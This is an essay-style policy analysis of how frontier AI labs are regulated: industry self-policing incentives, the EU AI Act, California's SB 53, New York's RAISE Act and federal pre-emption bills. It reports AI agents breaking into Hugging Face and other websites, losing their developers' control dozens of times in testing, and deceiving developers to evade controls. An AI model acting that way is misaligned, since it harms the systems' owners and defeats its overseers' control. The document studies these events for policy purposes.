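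In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, calls the screening of DNA orders largely an "honor system". Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, while a company that skips it may win the customer. Gammack argues that one careless supplier can undo everyone else's work, since a buyer needs only one company to say yes. He wants Congress to require screening, with audits and penalties. A law would also protect his company from cheaper competitors, but his account of the incentive is convincing. Anthropic has the same problem when researchers choose a competitor whose model answers more questions about biology.

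In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with the FBI's knowledge. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, and none broke the law by doing so. Some of the suppliers did screen their orders, so compulsory screening would need better methods as well as full participation. Gammack expects screening to get harder as AI helps people design dangerous sequences that don't resemble anything in the databases.

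### Which conditions AI labs meet

A company has a financial reason to follow an expensive standard only if breaking it costs more. Let *S* be what a lab saves by ignoring the standard, *p* the chance that somebody catches the lab, and *F* what the lab loses if caught. The lab complies when *pF* > *S*. If skipping a test saves $300 million and inspectors catch three out of four violators, the penalty has to exceed $400 million. Both *p* and *F* were close to zero in the early years of Responsible Care, but substantial for a nuclear company.

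| Condition | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | DNA synthesis | Frontier labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent or peer inspection | No | Yes | Not as a rule | At some labs, by invitation |
| A serious penalty for breaking the standard | No | Yes | No | No |
| A regulator ready to step in | For pollution laws, not the code | Yes | No | Only in part |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Somewhat | Very much | Somewhat | Somewhat |
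| All relevant companies take part | No | Yes | No | No |
| Members compete for customers | Yes | Hardly at first | Yes | Yes, fiercely |

Labs have made the most progress on inspection. METR works inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed up outside assessors, so these labs could plausibly agree to have the same evaluators run the same tests at both. That would raise *p*. It would also avoid Musk's problem of showing secrets to competitors, because the evaluators would not work for a rival lab.

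Penalties are much weaker. Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would embarrass a lab but not stop it from selling a model. A private body could withhold a safety certificate, but this would matter only if insurers or large customers required one, and there is little sign of that yet. Competitors that punished a lab by jointly refusing to do business with it could face an antitrust suit.

An accident at one lab does some damage to the others. The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic has warned investors that a serious incident at any lab could harm the whole industry. But demand for AI did not collapse after the summer's break-ins. After Three Mile Island, utilities could see that another accident might close all their plants. If labs do not expect an accident elsewhere to hurt them nearly as much, they have less reason to pay for policing one another.

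Labs also cannot count on all their rivals taking part, because Zuckerberg has refused and Chinese competitors may too. The nuclear companies did not face this kind of foreign competition, because a foreign operator could not open a carelessly run plant in Pennsylvania and take their customers.

The labs could still agree now on steps such as common tests, a shared record of incidents and evaluators who work at several companies. These steps are cheap and fairly safe legally, and a later regulator could build on them. But they would not make a lab hold back a profitable model for two months while its competitors sold theirs. That would require a body with power over all the labs, and in the United States only Congress can create one.

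## What the laws require and how long they took

Congress has not created such a body, and no federal law yet requires labs to test their models or report on their dangers. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some of this. All three draw heavily on practices the labs had already developed for themselves.

### The rules and their dates

| Law | Proposed | In effect | What it demands of a large developer | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
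|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Test its strongest models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and critical incidents | The attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation |
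| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus disclosures filed with the state | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on auditing | February 2025 | SB 813 on 1 January 2027 | Nothing; a lab may choose an independent assessment | State agencies set conditions for assessors and auditors | None for a lab that goes without one |

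The EU's duties came first and carry by far the largest fines. A company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models; legislators added them during the negotiations. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has it. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone other parts of the Act did not change the dates for these duties.

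A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, assess their models under it and report the results to the AI Office. Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to obey the Act and show in another way that it does.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each company must have a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and decides whether a model is safe enough to release or to use extensively inside the company. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and send the state confidential summaries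 of the dangers from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law therefore covers some of the dangers that arise before release.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the law closer to California's. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

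In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditing. SB 813 lets the state recognise "independent verification organisations", which must show expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary. A legislative analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls these organisations "super-auditors" because they could judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their conduct, according to CIO Dive.

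Neither law requires a lab to hire an auditor. MLex (2026) treats them as groundwork for later audit requirements. That order is sensible, because a duty to hire an auditor means little if anyone can claim to be one. Illinois has already gone further with SB 315, passed in 2026, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first American law to require outside safety auditors.

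### How a lab's own policy becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose a lab writes that it will test every model for dangerous biological knowledge before its staff use the model widely. Until 2026, a lab that skipped the test risked embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can sue it. The legislature left the lab to decide whether the test was necessary and how to run it.

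The legislature explained this choice in the law itself. It found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's law also requires large developers to implement, publish and follow their frameworks, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026) explains.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise. Public bodies gain the power to verify what the companies claim. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, though this does not affect whether the reasoning is sound.

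This arrangement gives Zuckerberg and Amodei each part of what they want. Engineers keep control of the methods, and every large lab is legally required to do what it has said it will do. But this kind of law does not create a common standard, because a company that promises less has less to do. SaferAI's scores show how much the companies' commitments differ.

A lab can also lower its own standard. A framework rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026 needs no one's approval, but SB 53 requires a lab that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

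Anthropic has a main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate framework for complying with SB 53. Critics call the compliance framework weaker. If they are right, Anthropic could break a promise in its main policy without breaching its duty to follow the framework. A lab has an incentive to promise less in the compliance framework, because each specific promise there creates a possible violation. SB 53 can still apply to statements in the main policy, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk, unless the lab made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

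The fine alone is too small to change a lab's calculations. A lab that saved $300 million by skipping a test would risk a fine of $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered. Breaches may also go unnoticed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does prohibit retaliation against whistleblowing employees who manage these risks, but legislators removed contractors from that protection late in the process.

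### The break-in that SB 53 did not cover

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials said that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four kinds:

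- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A lab loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

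The attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so the first three kinds don't fit. The fourth comes closest, since OpenAI had been testing its agents' ability to exploit software, not their ability to deceive. But the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe was materially greater.

Late amendments to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The narrower law also did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Newsom's office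 responded that the law "was designed to be updated", according to Mission Local.

In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill more demanding than SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring during training and testing, so that a lab would notice a model getting past another company's security. OpenAI had already adopted such monitoring itself, so it had good reason to want its competitors to pay for it too.

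California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing on 16 November without waiting for an amendment. He blamed the testing on a culture that put growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit's two claims rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) mentions no claim under SB 53.

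The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office, which was investigating it, that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, its models reached non-public data on Australian government websites. These disclosures suggest how much a narrow reporting duty can leave out.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The state also wants court orders, and one restricting how OpenAI may test its models would matter much more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the claims. The case somewhat supports Khan's view that enforcers need not wait for new laws, but it also means a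 judge may have to decide what counts as careful testing without a statute to go by.

### The length of the wait

Anthropic published the first lab safety framework in September 2023, when Claude 2 was its newest model. The next table shows the number of calendar months from then to the first binding duty in each place. It uses Claude's whole-number generations as a rough measure of progress and leaves out the many releases between them.

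| Place | First binding duty | Months | New Claude generations in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2025 | 23 | Two: Claude 3 and 4 |
| California | January 2026 | 28 | Two: Claude 3 and 4 |
| New York | January 2027 | 40 | Three: Claude 3, 4 and 5 |
| United States as a whole | None by December 2026 | 39 so far | Three: Claude 3, 4 and 5 |

Counting from September 2023 is harsh on legislators, because frameworks were then one company's experiment rather than an industry practice. Most labs didn't promise frameworks until the Seoul summit in May 2024. From that summit, the wait was 15 months in the EU, 20 in California and 32 in New York.

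Legislatures can also move faster than these figures suggest. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* dates SB 53's introduction to 7 January 2025 and its signing to 29 September, less than nine months later. California could have had a law sooner, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In New York, most of the delay came after the legislature voted, with more than 18 months between the vote and the day the duties begin.

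It is hard to name a disaster that an earlier law would have prevented. The best case to examine is the Hugging Face break-in, where the law was limited in a different way in each place. In the EU, the duties already applied, but the Commission could not fine anyone until three weeks later, and it is unclear how far the AI Act covers a research model that a company never meant to release. New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act seven months earlier, but it was not yet in effect. California's law was in effect, but its definition was too narrow to cover the break-in, so an earlier start date would have made no difference there.

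The downside of waiting is also growing. If Anthropic keeps up the doubled pace that METR estimated, a one-year gap between signing a law and applying it will allow as much progress as a two-year gap did before.

The three legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois safety laws share this worry. On 4 September, eight days before Amodei's essay, they publicly asked the labs to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with outside verification. According to KTVU, they said progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". They did not offer the agreement as a substitute for law, but they thought the labs could act sooner than legislators could.

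### Congress and the states

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 made testing before release voluntary. An earlier order, from December 2025, told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The campaign against state laws had stalled in the courts by June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding (or "pre-empting") SB 53 would probably take an act of Congress.

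In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the main House proposal, a 269-page draft. It would have required large labs to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, so a single 90-day breach might have cost $90 million, compared with $1 million in California. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models.

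The two authors later split the draft into separate bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on 23 July and contains the rules on catastrophic risk, including published plans, incident reports and review by independent verification organisations. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office (cited in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The bill was still a proposal at the start of December.

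Supporters of federal pre-emption of state AI laws fear what Representative Erin Houchin calls "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that states have protected people while Congress stalled. Attorney General Bonta also opposes pre-emption, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) counts three federal attempts so far to stop states from regulating AI.

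For frontier safety, a patchwork of differing state laws is still mostly a prediction. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own. The exchange Obernolte and Trahan offered could still be a good one, because no state law has penalties like those in their proposal. But under the June draft, both the audits and the freeze on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. States could then have to start making rules again, for models far stronger than today's.

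Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill would legally require AI developers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, an obligation known as a duty of care. It would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). A duty of care stays relevant longer than a list of tests because what counts as reasonable can change with the technology. Its drawback is that a lab may not learn what the duty required until a court rules on it after the harm has occurred.

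On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, allowed the government to block a model only if it persuaded a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and overrode some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. The outline that Amodei published six weeks later was stricter on all these points. Legislators would be wise to ask which version Anthropic's lobbyists are now promoting.

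International commitments are weaker still. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### Can a law come too early?

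A premature law can make a poor practice compulsory and keep it in place after engineers have found a better one. Ziosi sees a dilemma, because delaying the law leaves society exposed to serious risks. The danger of locking in a poor practice is real, since Anthropic abandoned its own preset tests after about a year.

SB 53 mostly avoids this danger of treating a passing safety technique as permanent, because it prescribes no tests. A lab that finds a better method can change its framework and publish the reason. But the law's definition of a reportable incident failed in its first year for a different reason. Legislators had narrowed the reporting duty too far, excluding most events that stop short of serious physical harm.

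Correcting such a mistake takes longer in California than it needs to. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general update parts of the law by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). The final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes once a year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass them. SB 53 took 265 days from introduction to signature. If Anthropic kept releasing models at its autumn pace, it would put out five more before a similar bill passed. New York gave its new office the power to write rules, which should let it fix a bad definition faster.

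SB 1047 is the hardest case to judge. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible. Newsom vetoed the bill, and two years later he ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The shutdown requirement was partly ahead of the technology, since the research still had to be done, but it is also partly true that California lost two years in which a legal duty would have pushed labs to do that research. The audit requirement was not ahead of what was possible, because outside organisations were already assessing models in 2024.

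How much evidence a legislature needs therefore depends on what it wants to require. A rule that specifies how to test for deception would probably be out of date within a year. Requiring labs to report when their agents break into somebody else's computers would last longer, because people can recognise a break-in without agreeing on how to measure alignment.
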